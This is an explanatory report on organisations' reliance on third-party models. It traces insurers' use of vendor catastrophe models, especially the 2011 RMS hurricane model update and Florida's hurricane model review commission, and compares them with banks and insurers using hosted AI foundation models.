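# Reliance on third-party AI models that users neither understand nor validate

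## Vendor models and what it means to validate one

A vendor model is one that a company builds and other organisations pay to use. Since the 1990s, insurers have rented software that simulates hurricanes and earthquakes, and have used its results to set premiums and decide how much capital to hold. Banks, hospitals and public offices now similarly rent foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted by many organisations to different tasks. They use the output to help make decisions about claims, loans and patients.

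This arrangement leaves users responsible for models they don't control. An insurer that sells cover too cheaply has to pay the claims, even if a vendor's software set the price, and a loan officer has to give a rejected applicant a reason. But the vendor chose the data and assumptions, and it decides when to release the next version. Supervisors have mostly left the responsibility with the user. In the UK, the Treasury has brought four large cloud companies under direct oversight, but financial firms are still responsible for their own checks on outside suppliers, as Wraight reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The checks a firm can make depend on what is inside the model and how much of it the vendor lets the firm see.

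### Inside a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model estimates what disasters would cost an insurer, given the properties it covers. The historical record of severe hurricanes is short, so the vendor generates a large catalogue of artificial storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability. For each storm, the model calculates the hazard at every insured address, such as peak wind speed or water depth. A damage function then converts the hazard into damage, such as the share of its value that a wooden house of a given age loses at a given wind speed. Finally, the model applies the insurance terms, because the insurer pays only the part of a loss above the deductible, which the owner bears, and below the policy limit.

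These steps compound. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and the deductible is $8,000. If the damage function gives 10% damage, the loss is $40,000 and the insurer pays $32,000. If it gives 5%, the loss is $20,000 and the insurer pays $12,000. Halving one number inside the vendor's software cuts the insurer's payment by more than 60%.

According to *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by a working party of Oxford academics, insurers, brokers and model vendors, the insurer enters street addresses, sums insured and deductibles. The vendor supplies the probabilities, damage functions and simulation method, and the model returns two kinds of result.

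One is the average annual loss, which is the mean loss per year across all simulated years. Suppose a model contained only two storms, independent of each other. One has a 1% chance of striking in any year and would cost the insurer $200m; the other has a 4% chance and would cost $50m. The average annual loss is 0.01 × $200m + 0.04 × $50m, or $4m. Premiums have to bring in at least that much, before expenses and profit.

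The other result is a curve that shows the chance that a year's losses will reach or exceed any given amount. Insurers read single points off this curve, such as the 1-in-100 loss, which a year's losses have a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding. In the example, the 1-in-100 loss is $200m. This figure affects how much capital the insurer holds and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) it buys.

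If the vendor then revises the chance of the rarer storm from 1% to 0.9%, the average annual loss falls from $4m to $3.8m, which an insurer might hardly notice. But the 1-in-100 loss falls from $200m to $50m, because the chance of a loss above $50m is now below 1%. A real model has thousands of events and a much smoother curve, so its results would not jump like this, but its figures for rare losses still depend on probabilities that nobody can check closely against history. A version shock is a large change in results that comes from a new model version, with no change in the insured buildings. Many insurers experienced one in 2011, when the vendor RMS updated its US hurricane model.

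### What the user of a hosted AI model can see

Most organisations that rent a foundation model use a hosted model, which runs on the computers of the vendor or a cloud company. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the model in its own work and decisions, sends in a prompt and receives an output, and can keep both. It can also read the vendor's documentation, which usually describes intended uses, some test results and some known weaknesses. It usually lacks the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds), the training data and the full record of the vendor's own tests. Manoles (2026), in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*, describes banks as validating a system they can observe only from outside. Manoles works in product marketing for risk and fraud at Thomson Reuters and has some interest in the problem looking large,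 but what vendors withhold is not in dispute.

The deployer may not control when the model changes either. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that ordinary supplier reviews assume the buyer decides when a new release goes live and can reproduce a failure on its own machines. With a hosted model, the supplier can change the model or its safety controls even when the buyer ships no new code, and the records needed to explain a failure are split between the two companies. Large companies can be dependent in this way too. Bouzoukas gives the example of Apple, which announced in January 2026 that it would base its next foundation models on Google's.

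Some vendors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly solve this problem by letting anyone download the weights. A deployer that runs such a model itself can freeze the version and repeat any test. But it still seldom has the training data, and having the weights does not make the model's behaviour easy to explain.

Insurers can usually question a catastrophe model more easily than users can question a foundation model. The inner steps of a catastrophe model have physical meaning, so an engineer who has never seen the code can still judge whether 10% damage to a brick house at a certain wind speed is plausible. A foundation model produces few intermediate figures that an outsider could judge in this way.

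### Understanding, evidence and power

People who call a vendor's model a "black box" may be complaining that they do not understand how it works, that they lack evidence it works for their intended use, or that they lack the power to change or refuse it.

A user can have understanding, evidence or power without having the other two. An insurer's analysts may understand a hurricane model well from reading its documentation, yet have no evidence that it suits the mobile homes that make up most of their business. A claims department that has run a hosted language model on a thousand of its old files has evidence about those files but almost no understanding of how the model works. A small firm may be able to prove that a model has a fault but lack the power to act on it, because the vendor declines to fix it and every client expects results from that model. Disclosure by the vendor helps with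 understanding. Testing on the user's own cases produces evidence, often without any disclosure. Power comes from contracts, a workable alternative, or the user's willingness to override the output.

### Validation, effective challenge and materiality

Bank supervisors have the most settled vocabulary for this. The current American version is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026. The agencies wrote it for statistical models and excluded generative AI, but three of its terms apply there too.

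Validating a model means using evidence to check whether it is reliable enough for a stated use and to find its limits. The result depends on the use as much as on the model. Suppose an insurer wants a hosted language model to pick out urgent letters, and tests it on 1,000 old letters, 40 of them urgent. The model misses 12 of the urgent letters and wrongly flags 8 others. It has sorted 980 letters correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but has caught only 28 of the 40 urgent ones, or 70%. That may be good enough for deciding which letters staff read first, but it is plainly not enough for deciding which letters nobody reads.

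One way to validate a model is to compare its outputs with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. Another is to examine its design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the theory. For catastrophe models, comparison with outcomes is weak for the rare events that cause the largest losses. If a storm has a 1% chance each year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. If the true chance is 2%, the chance of seeing none is still about 55%. An insurer therefore learns little from 30 quiet years about which figure is right, and has to rely on examining the design. The deployer of a hosted AI model often cannot examine the design, but a model that handles hundreds of letters a day soon produces plenty of outcomes to check.

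Validation also has to cover what a model leaves out. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party cites the 2011 Thai floods as an example. Catastrophe models did not count contingent business interruption, the income a company loses when a supplier or customer has to stop work. The floods hit many industrial estates at once, in a country with a quarter of the world's hard-drive market, and Lloyd's of London estimated its own liability at £1.4bn. Because some of the losses came from contingent business interruption, even a perfect estimate of the damage to flooded buildings would have been too low.

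Effective challenge is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model or its use changed. For example, an analyst may believe that a vendor's model underestimates coastal flooding. The company has effective challenge if this analyst knows the subject, does not report to the people who earn bonuses on the policies, and can make the company add 20% to the modelled losses, but not if the analyst can only write a memo that nobody has to answer. Reviewers cannot rewrite a vendor's code, so challenging a bought model nearly always means changing how the company uses it. The company may adjust the output, restrict the model to certain cases or stop using it. Insurers use the term "own view of risk" for their own judgement of what they stand to lose, which may differ from the vendor's figure.

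Materiality is how much a model's output matters to the user's decisions, and it determines how much validation to expect. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies judge it by how much business depends on the output and what the output is used for. A hosted model that tidies up meeting minutes needs little more than an occasional check, but the same model under the same contract needs much more validation once it recommends which claims to refuse. A vendor therefore cannot certify its model as validated for every customer, because it does not know what each one will do with the output.

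### Why users come to rely on vendors

Much of the reliance is sensible. Building a good hurricane model takes meteorologists, engineers, programmers and large collections of claims data, but a vendor can then sell it to a hundred insurers for little more than the cost of serving one. Few insurers could build an equally good model alone. The economics of foundation models are similar but more extreme. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI. The insurers gave efficiency and lower costs as their main motives for using it, and a shortage of skilled staff as one of their main obstacles. They also depended heavily on outside providers.

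Companies also use vendor models because others accept them, which is a strong reason in insurance. Underwriters, brokers and regulators all read the results of catastrophe models, and an insurer and a reinsurer can negotiate a price more easily when both start from a model they know. A company whose figures differ from those of the familiar model has to explain the difference to each of them. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party suspected that supervisors could add to this pressure by scrutinising mostly the models that do not fit their expectations. There is no close counterpart for foundation models yet, because trading partners rarely care which language model a company used to draft a letter.

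The white paper calls the harm from this reliance the "outsourcing of cognition". An insurer that rents its models has less reason to pay for people who understand them, and after some years its managers may be unable to criticise the output or work without it. The few vendors in the market also gain more authority than the quality of their models alone would justify. Several of its authors worked for vendors and for the insurers that buy from them, which makes the admission more credible. But the argument rests on experience, and the paper does not measure how much skill insurers have lost.

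### How far firms use outside AI models

The best recent figures come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and third-party products made up 39% of the AI systems they reported, compared with 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators warn that the respondents and the scope differed between years, which limits direct comparison. The percentages are also weighted towards the heaviest users, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, as Wraight noted. Highly material systems were only about 7% of the total, down from 16%, although their number had grown.

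Wraight reported that 24% of respondents to the same survey claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, while 77% claimed it for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, and 54% said that applying model risk principles to vendors' models was difficult. The firms were rating their own knowledge, so their actual understanding may be worse.

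The pattern is similar worldwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on answers from 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Among them, 63% of the financial firms and 65% of the regulators had built internal workflows on external foundation models. Five providers supplied more than 80% of the foundation models that respondents used. The 63% is a share of firms and the British 39% is a share of systems, so the two figures do not conflict. Counts of bought systems may also be too low, because a tool that a company regards as its own can be built on a vendor's model. The law firm DLA Piper, summarising the EIOPA survey, says that insurers usually do this for their core processes, developing the application in-house on top of a third-party or open-source model.

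The evidence is thinner outside finance. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023, but that figure includes both systems built in-house and systems bought from others. Most of the more than 2,000 small firms in a 2026 survey across 12 countries used off-the-shelf products, according to a summary by Portugal Global (2026), though the sample was not representative.

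The Cambridge researchers also asked who should be responsible when an AI system in finance causes harm. The most common answer among regulators, given by 38%, was that the regulated firm bears the primary responsibility. Only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed; both groups most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

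## The 2011 RMS hurricane model update

In February 2011 the Californian vendor Risk Management Solutions (RMS) released version 11 of its US hurricane model. When insurers ran the buildings they already covered through it, many got far larger loss estimates than before. PropertyCasualty360 reported that RMS tested the new version on a sample of its clients' portfolios of insured properties and found increases of 20% to 100%. The broker Marsh gave the same range for typical cases, but its extreme cases ran from a fall of 50% to a rise of 300%, according to Leader's Edge's *A Mighty Wind* (2011), and it thought that estimates for Texas and the Gulf coast could rise by 50% to 150%.

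### What RMS changed

RMS had last rebuilt the model's storms and winds in 2003, and in 2011 it revised nearly every step of the calculation. Lloyd's *External Catastrophe Model Validation* (2012), a worked example of how an insurer might check this model, summarises RMS's own documents on the changes.

The first change was to how hurricanes weaken over land, where they lose their main source of energy. In the old model, the weakening depended only on the time since landfall. Few real storms had been measured well enough to support a more detailed rule, so RMS simulated more than 1,000 years of hurricane landfalls and combined the results with data from real ones. Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, explained that the rate of weakening in the new version also depended on the storm's size and speed and on the terrain. Some storms in the model now carried damaging winds much further inland.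 "Basically, this makes Ohio a coastal state," Frank Pierson of the reinsurance broker Holborn told PropertyCasualty360.

In Florida, the update's effects often differed widely from the state average. Insurance Journal (2011) reported in June that, by RMS's calculations, expected losses for the whole state had risen by only 6.5% and wind risk had fallen in some coastal places, such as Miami-Dade. But in September, Insurance Journal (2011) reported that many companies specialising in inland homes had seen their modelled exposure rise by 50% to 70%.

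RMS also replaced its model of storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane drives ashore. The old model calculated surge from the storm's features at landfall. Hurricane Katrina exposed the flaw in this method in 2005. The storm had weakened to Category 3 on the five-point hurricane scale by landfall but still brought the surge of a Category 5 storm. The new model simulated the water throughout the storm's life at sea. On RMS's data for the whole insurance industry, surge now added 12% to the 1-in-100 loss, compared with 3% before. Part of the surge loss came from an assumption about "leakage", meaning flood claims that insurers pay on policies that exclude flood. An RMS executive attributed leakage to adjusters' mistakes and ambiguous contracts in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Model Supported by Sandy Damage* (2012).

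The damage functions changed mainly because of Hurricane Ike, which hit Texas in 2008. *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*, a set of slides by an RMS director (Kistler, 2011), reports that roofs failed at lower wind speeds than engineers and building codes had predicted. RMS had collected building-level data on more than $2bn of claims from the storm. Schools fared especially badly, partly because of their gyms and large windows.

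The last change was to the frequency of storms. RMS offered its users a long-term set of frequencies, which follows the historical record, and a medium-term set, first issued in 2006, which forecasts the next five years. The medium-term frequencies were higher because the Atlantic was in a warm and active phase. For version 11, RMS stopped asking a panel of experts to weigh the competing forecasts and instead weighted each one by how well it would have predicted the previous 50 years. The new medium-term set still had about 20% more landfalls than the long-term one, but the mix of storms was different. Major hurricanes (Category 3 or above) were now 39% more frequent than in the long-term set, up from 22%, and weaker storms were 11% more frequent, down from 16%.

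This adjustment mattered more than all the others combined. The industry's 1-in-100 loss rose by 51%, and Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012) attributes 59% of the rise to the medium-term frequencies, 26% to storm surge and 15% to wind and damage functions, or about 30, 13 and 8 percentage points. Inland wind, the subject of the Ohio joke, was therefore a small part of the total, although it was decisive for an insurer of inland houses. The medium-term frequencies contributed the most but had the least data behind them, because few major hurricanes reach the United States in any decade.

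### How a frequency becomes a loss

The two-storm model in the previous section gave an average annual loss of $4m. Suppose a new version raises the yearly chance of the $200m storm from 1% to 1.5%. The average annual loss becomes 0.015 × $200m + 0.04 × $50m, or $5m, a 25% increase even though the insurer has not covered any new buildings. If the insurer collects $4.5m a year in premiums, its expected profit of $0.5m before expenses becomes an expected loss of $0.5m.

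The 1-in-100 loss remains $200m here, because the model contains no larger storm. But a loss of that size now comes once in 67 years on average instead of once in 100. In a real model, both figures change. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance pointed out in a presentation that the industry's 1-in-100 loss had risen by about 50%, while the old 1-in-100 loss had become 150% more likely, or once in 40 years. Both numbers describe the same change, but a board that hears only one may react quite differently depending on which one it hears.

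Expected losses rise more for anyone who bears only the largest losses, which is roughly how catastrophe bonds work. If investors lose their money only when the $200m storm strikes, their expected loss rises by half, from 1% to 1.5% of what they invested, while the insurer's average annual loss rises by a quarter.

### Reinsurance prices and ratings

Insurers renew much of their reinsurance on 1 January and most of the rest between April and July. In January 2011, the risk-adjusted price of US catastrophe reinsurance fell by 6% to 10%, even though reinsurers knew that a new RMS model was coming, according to *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011) in GC Capital Ideas, published by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) says that reinsurers generally reported price rises of 5% to 10% between April and July. Pina Albo of Munich Reinsurance America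 put the June and July increases for large accounts at somewhat more than 10% and attributed much of the rise to version 11 of the RMS model.

These movements are small compared with a 51% rise in the industry's 1-in-100 loss. Reinsurers had plenty of capital and were competing for business, and many had already adjusted the old model's results upward. The January 2012 renewals did not show the full effect that many people had expected. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012) quotes Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, as saying that version 11 "wasn't the driving factor".

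Insurers worried at least as much about rating agencies, which grade their ability to pay claims. Before the release, A.M. Best told Guy Carpenter that it would give companies no grace period. Its position seems to have softened by June. According to Kistler, it said that a model change alone does not change ratings. Standard & Poor's *Global Reinsurance Highlights* (2011) explained that the agency would give insurers a reasonable time to study version 11. It would then mark down a company that rejected the model because the results looked too high, unless the company could justify its view. It also disliked companies simply raising their risk limits to fit the new figures. Some insurers and reinsurers responded to the update by buying more reinsurance, raising debt or writing less business, while others did nothing.

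### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The modelled probability of that loss largely determines the bond's rating, so a new version of the model could change the rating with little human judgement involved. On 18 April, seven weeks after the release, Standard & Poor's warned that it might downgrade 17 bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011). Under the new version, expected losses on the outstanding bonds that RMS had modelled were 90% higher on average, and the agency eventually downgraded 11 bonds.

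Before deciding on the first ten bonds, Standard & Poor's obtained results from the rival modeller AIR Worldwide as well as from RMS, Insurance Journal (2011) reported in July. An RMS managing director objected that the agency had not asked for RMS's figures on the bonds that AIR had modelled. *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) pointed out that two identical bonds could now carry different ratings because different vendors had modelled them.

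Companies that wanted to sell new hurricane bonds held back. Nakada wrote that none wanted to use a model that was about to change, or to be the first to sell a bond based on version 11. Standard & Poor's rated $601m of new bonds in the second quarter of 2011, down from $1.9bn a year earlier, and considered the new model a key reason for the drop. The comparison probably overstates the model's effect, because issuers had sold a record $870m in the first quarter, perhaps to avoid the usual rush before the hurricane season.

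The shift from RMS to AIR was sharper. RMS had modelled nearly a third of the American hurricane bonds outstanding when version 11 came out. In the rest of 2011, it modelled one new catastrophe bond, which covered earthquakes, while AIR worked on 16 transactions, according to Artemis' *AIR Worldwide dominates catastrophe bond risk modelling in 2011*. Companies issuing bonds had an obvious reason to prefer the modeller whose model gave a lower expected loss, so the move to AIR is poor evidence that AIR's model was more accurate.

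Investors hardly changed what they were willing to pay for bonds. Before 2011, as a rule of thumb, a bond paid a margin of 5% plus twice its expected loss, so a bond with an expected loss of 1% paid 7%. Version 11 roughly doubled that expected loss to 2%, which would have required a margin of 9% under the old rule. But existing bonds continued to trade at their old prices, as if the rule had become 5% plus the new expected loss. Nakada concluded that investors trusted the models to rank bonds by risk, but used something else, perhaps intuition, to decide how much they wanted to be paid.

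### The model and the disasters of 2011

Eleven days after the release, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and cost insurers about $30bn. New Zealand had suffered a major earthquake in February, and tornadoes in the United States in April and May cost insurers about another $10bn. Insured losses for the first half of the year passed $60bn. Any rise in reinsurance prices that summer therefore had at least two possible causes, the catastrophe losses and the model update, and Guy Carpenter lists both without estimating how much of the increase each caused.

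Regional differences in price rises help a little to separate the effect of the updated models from that of the losses. Standard & Poor's found that prices rose substantially only in the regions and types of business that had suffered losses. Reinsurance for Japanese earthquake policies with claims went up by as much as 50%. The agency described the rise for American property as modest and attributed it to the updated vendor models. It judged that the reduction in reinsurers' capital from heavy losses abroad had little effect on American prices, since the large reinsurers it studied still had $35bn to $40bn more capital than their ratings required.

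Catastrophe bond ratings separate the effect of the model from that of actual disasters more clearly, because the agency gave a reason for each downgrade. By August, it had downgraded 11 bonds because of the RMS model and five because of the year's disasters, four for the events in Japan and one for the tornadoes.

### The dispute over version 11

The best-known critic was Karen Clark, who had developed the first hurricane catastrophe model and founded the company that became AIR. By 2011 she ran her own consultancy. She called a 150% increase for the mid-Atlantic states "silly" and argued that a new version is not necessarily better, since fixing one part of a model can break another. She thought insurers should work with a range of large losses that they can understand, and use the models as a rough guide.

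Clark had criticised the medium-term frequencies before the release. In January she reported that the vendors' short-term forecasts had exceeded actual hurricane losses for 2006 to 2010 by as much as $53bn, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). According to a later PropertyCasualty360 (2011) report, RMS replied that the frequencies were averages of what might happen and were never meant to predict a particular five years. That defence is fair, but it means users have to trust the forecast largely on the basis of its reasoning.

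RMS's competitors instead criticized the size and lateness of the change. Ming Lee, AIR's chief executive, told Insurance Journal that users of a robust model should not see dramatic changes without very good explanations. His colleague Uday Virkud said that the science of inland wind had been available to everyone and that "someone was behind the curve". EQECAT, the third large vendor, had updated its hurricane model six times in five years, its president told Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Cat modellers* (2011), so its clients had faced no sudden jump. Both companies were trying to win RMS's customers, and AIR's own model had been less stable than its executives implied. Its 2010 update had changed the average annual loss of Guy Carpenter's clients by anything from minus 21% to plus 62%. A stable model is also not necessarily accurate, since it can be wrong by the same amount every year.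 The competitors' point about timing was stronger, because eight years of new wind research is easier to absorb in several updates than in one.

RMS answered that it had a duty to pass on what it had learned, whether the estimates went up or down. It also said that it had given months of warning, which Kistler's slides support. They show that RMS shared the new methods in spring 2010, the direction of the changes in October, figures for wind in November and figures for surge in February 2011. After the release, the company prepared more than 130 analyses of how the change affected particular clients.

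Even with these warnings, an insurer could know for a year that its results would change without knowing by how much. Nobody outside RMS had a test copy, and the advance figures came from industry-wide data. Guy Carpenter warned in January that the change for an actual portfolio could differ from those figures by more than 100%. Ryan Ogaard, the RMS executive in charge of the model, later admitted to "a few disconnects" between what some clients expected and what they got.

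RMS could also cite outside reviews. A hurricane scientist at Florida State University had examined the storms and winds, and Florida's hurricane modelling commission approved the model in June. But the commission does not review storm surge or medium-term frequencies, which together accounted for 85% of the rise in the industry's 1-in-100 loss.

### Later storms and later versions

Hurricane Sandy gave the surge model its first big test in October 2012, when it flooded parts of New York and New Jersey. RMS estimated the insured loss at $20bn to $25bn, AIR at $16bn to $22bn and EQECAT at $10bn to $20bn, as Insurance Journal's *RMS* (2012) reported. RMS said the damage supported its revised model. According to Artemis' *RMS on Sandy loss estimate, Paradex estimate and catastrophe bonds at risk*, the first official industry estimate was only $11bn, but RMS replied that such estimates can double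 over time. Even a perfect match would have tested only the flooding and damage in version 11, not its storm frequencies.

In July 2013 RMS revised its hurricane frequencies after its researchers found that US landfalls do not rise in proportion to the number of Atlantic hurricanes (Carrier Management, 2013). The version 13 forecast had fewer landfalls than the previous one, but still more than the long-term average. RMS also changed its leakage assumption because insurers had tightened their policy wording and claims handling, and it cited Sandy as confirmation, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Announces Another Update* (2013). It expected modelled losses to fall overall. RMS had now changed the component behind most of the 2011 increase less than two and a half years after introducing it.

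RMS later revised its damage functions upward. Guy Carpenter's *Model Change Management* (2024), a review of version 23, reports that recent hurricanes showed that version 22 underestimated the vulnerability of some types of building. RMS's 2011 finding that buildings perform worse than the codes suggest has therefore held up better than its storm forecast.

### A bad model, a better one, or unprepared users

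Version 11 was probably a better model of wind, surge and damage than the one it replaced. It used ten times as many wind observations, and the old version had estimated losses from Ike well below the actual claims. A good fit to Ike would prove little by itself, since RMS had used those claims to build the new damage functions. The medium-term frequencies had much weaker support, yet RMS combined them with everything else in a single loss figure. A user who saw only that an estimated loss had risen by 51% could not tell how much of the rise came from billions of dollars of claims data and how much from a disputed forecast.

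The update's effect also depended on the insurer using it. In Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011), Michael Kerner of the insurer Zurich complained that his company had essentially the same portfolio as the day before and only the model had changed. The buildings had not changed, but they may have been riskier all along than anyone had thought. The insurer XL, which ran version 11 alongside other models of its own, reported no impact.

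An insurer's own view of risk softens the effect of a new model version. Suppose the old model gives a 1-in-100 loss of $100m, and an insurer adds 30% because it thinks the model is too low for inland wind, making $130m. The new version gives $151m, and the insurer decides that the addition is no longer necessary. Its figure rises by 16%, while that of a competitor using the raw output rises by 51%. Nakada reported that sophisticated users had commonly made such additions to version 10 and found version 11 closer to their own intuition.

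Guy Carpenter found that some other companies could not switch models because their pricing and risk monitoring relied on RMS's output. Yet many insurers challenged the release once they had studied it, by using the long-term frequencies, changing the leakage assumption or blending RMS's results with those of another vendor. By October, Kistler claimed that 90% of clients had adopted the new wind and surge models. So users broadly accepted the parts with the most physical evidence and disputed the frequencies and the leakage, the two assumptions that RMS revised in 2013. They deserve some credit for this, though an insurer also has a financial reason to doubt any figure that raises its costs.

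Insurers were not entirely free to disagree with the model, because other companies were reading the same results. Kerner said that Zurich could not ignore version 11 if the rating agencies might pay attention to it. Lee, who wanted insurers to feel free to choose AIR, said that the agencies would accept a different model, or a different weighting of models, from any company that could explain its choice. He added that many insurers believed otherwise.

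## Florida's public review of hurricane models

In 2011 each insurer had to decide for itself how far to trust RMS's new model. But under an arrangement Florida had already adopted, an insurer that wants the state to approve its home insurance prices must base the hurricane part on a model that a public body has examined.

The Florida Legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew struck the state and left insurers with far larger losses than they had planned for. Legislators wanted estimates good enough to keep prices from being too high or too low, according to the Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). They also expected the Commission to settle disputes among actuaries about methods.

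The law has become stricter since then. An older text published by the Florida Senate allowed insurers to use the Commission's standards in their rate filings, which are requests for approval of their prices. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) requires them to use the standards. Insurers also may not modify or adjust an accepted model when they calculate hurricane losses for a filing. The state's insurance regulators still make the final decision on prices.

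### A review, step by step

The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38, covering general matters, meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, actuarial calculations and computing. Two of the three new standards require vendors to document how they use AI in developing the model and its software. Vendors had until early November 2026 to apply for a review under this edition, and the Commission plans to vote between May and July 2027.

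The vendor first submits a document explaining how its model meets each standard, signed by qualified experts in each field. The document must show how much the changes since the last accepted version, individually and combined, alter the statewide average annual loss. An insurer needs this kind of breakdown to tell a well-supported change from a doubtful one.

The vendor also runs the model on data that the Commission supplies, so that all models undergo the same tests. Some of the data describe real homes covered by the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. For these homes, the vendor reports figures such as the average annual loss and the 1-in-100 loss. Other tests use imaginary houses, such as a wooden house from 1980 with small roof nails and unprotected windows, and a wooden house from 2007 with metal straps holding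 down the roof. A model that produced higher losses for the second house would plainly be flawed. Finally, the vendor compares the model's results with insurers' actual claims from hurricanes such as Irma in 2017 and Ian in 2022.

A group of outside experts, called the Professional Team, then checks the submission for gaps. In 2023 it told RMS that the company had left out a list of databases and the number of policies behind part of its damage analysis (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2023). A vendor that does not fill such gaps in time has to wait for the next round of reviews.

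Next, the team visits the vendor. Its *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Moody's, which now owns RMS, records a four-day visit. The experts can ask for the code, the claims data and the research behind any part of the model. They also watch the model run, because a vendor could otherwise adjust it just to produce good test results. They check whether the model meets the standards but do not give an opinion on whether its approach is appropriate.

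Vendors would not allow this review without protection for their trade secrets. According to a Florida Senate analysis, if all of a model's internal details became public, a competitor could copy it and the vendor would lose the model's entire value. So the experts delete their files before they leave, and the vendor may remove pages from their notebooks. The experts are not allowed to tell the Commission's members what they learned. Instead, the vendor presents its secrets to the members at a closed meeting, using numbered copies that it collects before anyone leaves the room. The vendor may leave out anything that its contracts with other companies forbid it to reveal.

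The Commission's members vote in public, and a model must win a majority on every standard. A vendor whose model fails one can appeal. Acceptance under the 2025 standards expires on 1 November 2029. The official letter describes an accepted model as "sufficiently accurate and reliable", but the Commission defines "accurate" as meeting its standards, so the phrase means little more than that the model passed.

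The members also depend heavily on the Professional Team. Five of the Commission's 12 seats were empty in November 2025, including those reserved for experts in meteorology, statistics and computing.

Acceptance covers one version of a model. If a vendor discovers that the model its clients are using differs from the accepted version, it has to tell the Commission. If the difference changes expected losses by more than 1% in any ZIP code, the Commission immediately suspends the model's acceptance, and the vendor has 60 days to correct the model. Even a change to the surrounding software needs a letter. Moody's asked for approval of one such update on 20 June 2025, and the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) replied six days later. Vendors also report errors during a review. Verisk, formerly AIR, told the Commission in June 2023 it had found discrepancies in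 its model, and the experts carried out an additional review that November.

### What the public can see

Anyone can read the standards, the final submissions, the experts' reports and the transcripts of the public meetings. The submission by Moody's RMS (2023), for example, is on the Commission's website. A homeowner's advocate or a rival scientist can therefore learn in general terms how a model works and what it predicts for each ZIP code.

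The public can't see the code, and vendors may also withhold some of the most useful test results as trade secrets, including those from the test on imaginary houses and from a comparison with claims at Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. An outsider may know that a model passed these tests without knowing how well it did.

### The dispute over medium-term frequencies

The Commission's hardest case was the five-year storm forecast that RMS introduced in 2006. RMS said the forecast would raise expected losses by 40% in Florida and along the Gulf coast (Insurance Journal, *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent*, 2006). That November, Claims Journal (2006) reported that RMS had confirmed the figure after consulting a second panel of experts, and that the increase further north was 25% to 30%. Both increases are relative to the losses expected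 from the average frequency of storms since 1900.

RMS had based its first forecast on one meeting. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, describes how RMS brought four scientists together in a Bermuda hotel in October 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina. The company asked them how many hurricanes would form and reach land in the next five years. Their estimates differed, but all were above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, an increase of 43%.

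One of the four, James Elsner of Florida State University, said he had expected a scholarly discussion but that "we were just winging it". His research suggested storm activity would move north towards the Carolinas, but he said the meeting had no time to discuss where storms would go. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. Another participant, Kerry Emanuel of MIT, later doubted that anyone could make a credible five-year forecast of major hurricanes. A third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again.

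RMS submitted a model with the new frequencies to Florida in 2007. The Commission's standards required frequencies based on the historical record since 1900, and its Professional Team objected. According to St. John, the team wrote in a draft report that the change failed tests of credibility and bias, and asked why RMS had consulted so few scientists and how it had picked them. *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay*, published by the Florida law firm Colodny Fass, says that the Commission's process rejected this version in May, while St. John says that RMS withdrew it before a vote. RMS then submitted a version based on the historical average, which the Commission accepted.

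Hemant Shah, RMS's chief executive, accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. The state had a political interest in low prices, and a long-term average can understate risk if the climate has changed. However, the Commission could check the historical record but had little way to check the averaged opinions of four people.

The storms of the next five years supported the Commission's choice, though not decisively. RMS's forecast implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States by the end of 2010. Four occurred, none of them in Florida. If hurricanes strike independently of each other, the chance of four or fewer landfalls in five years is about 1.5% if the true average is 11, and still only about 5.5% if it is 9, which is close to the long-term record.

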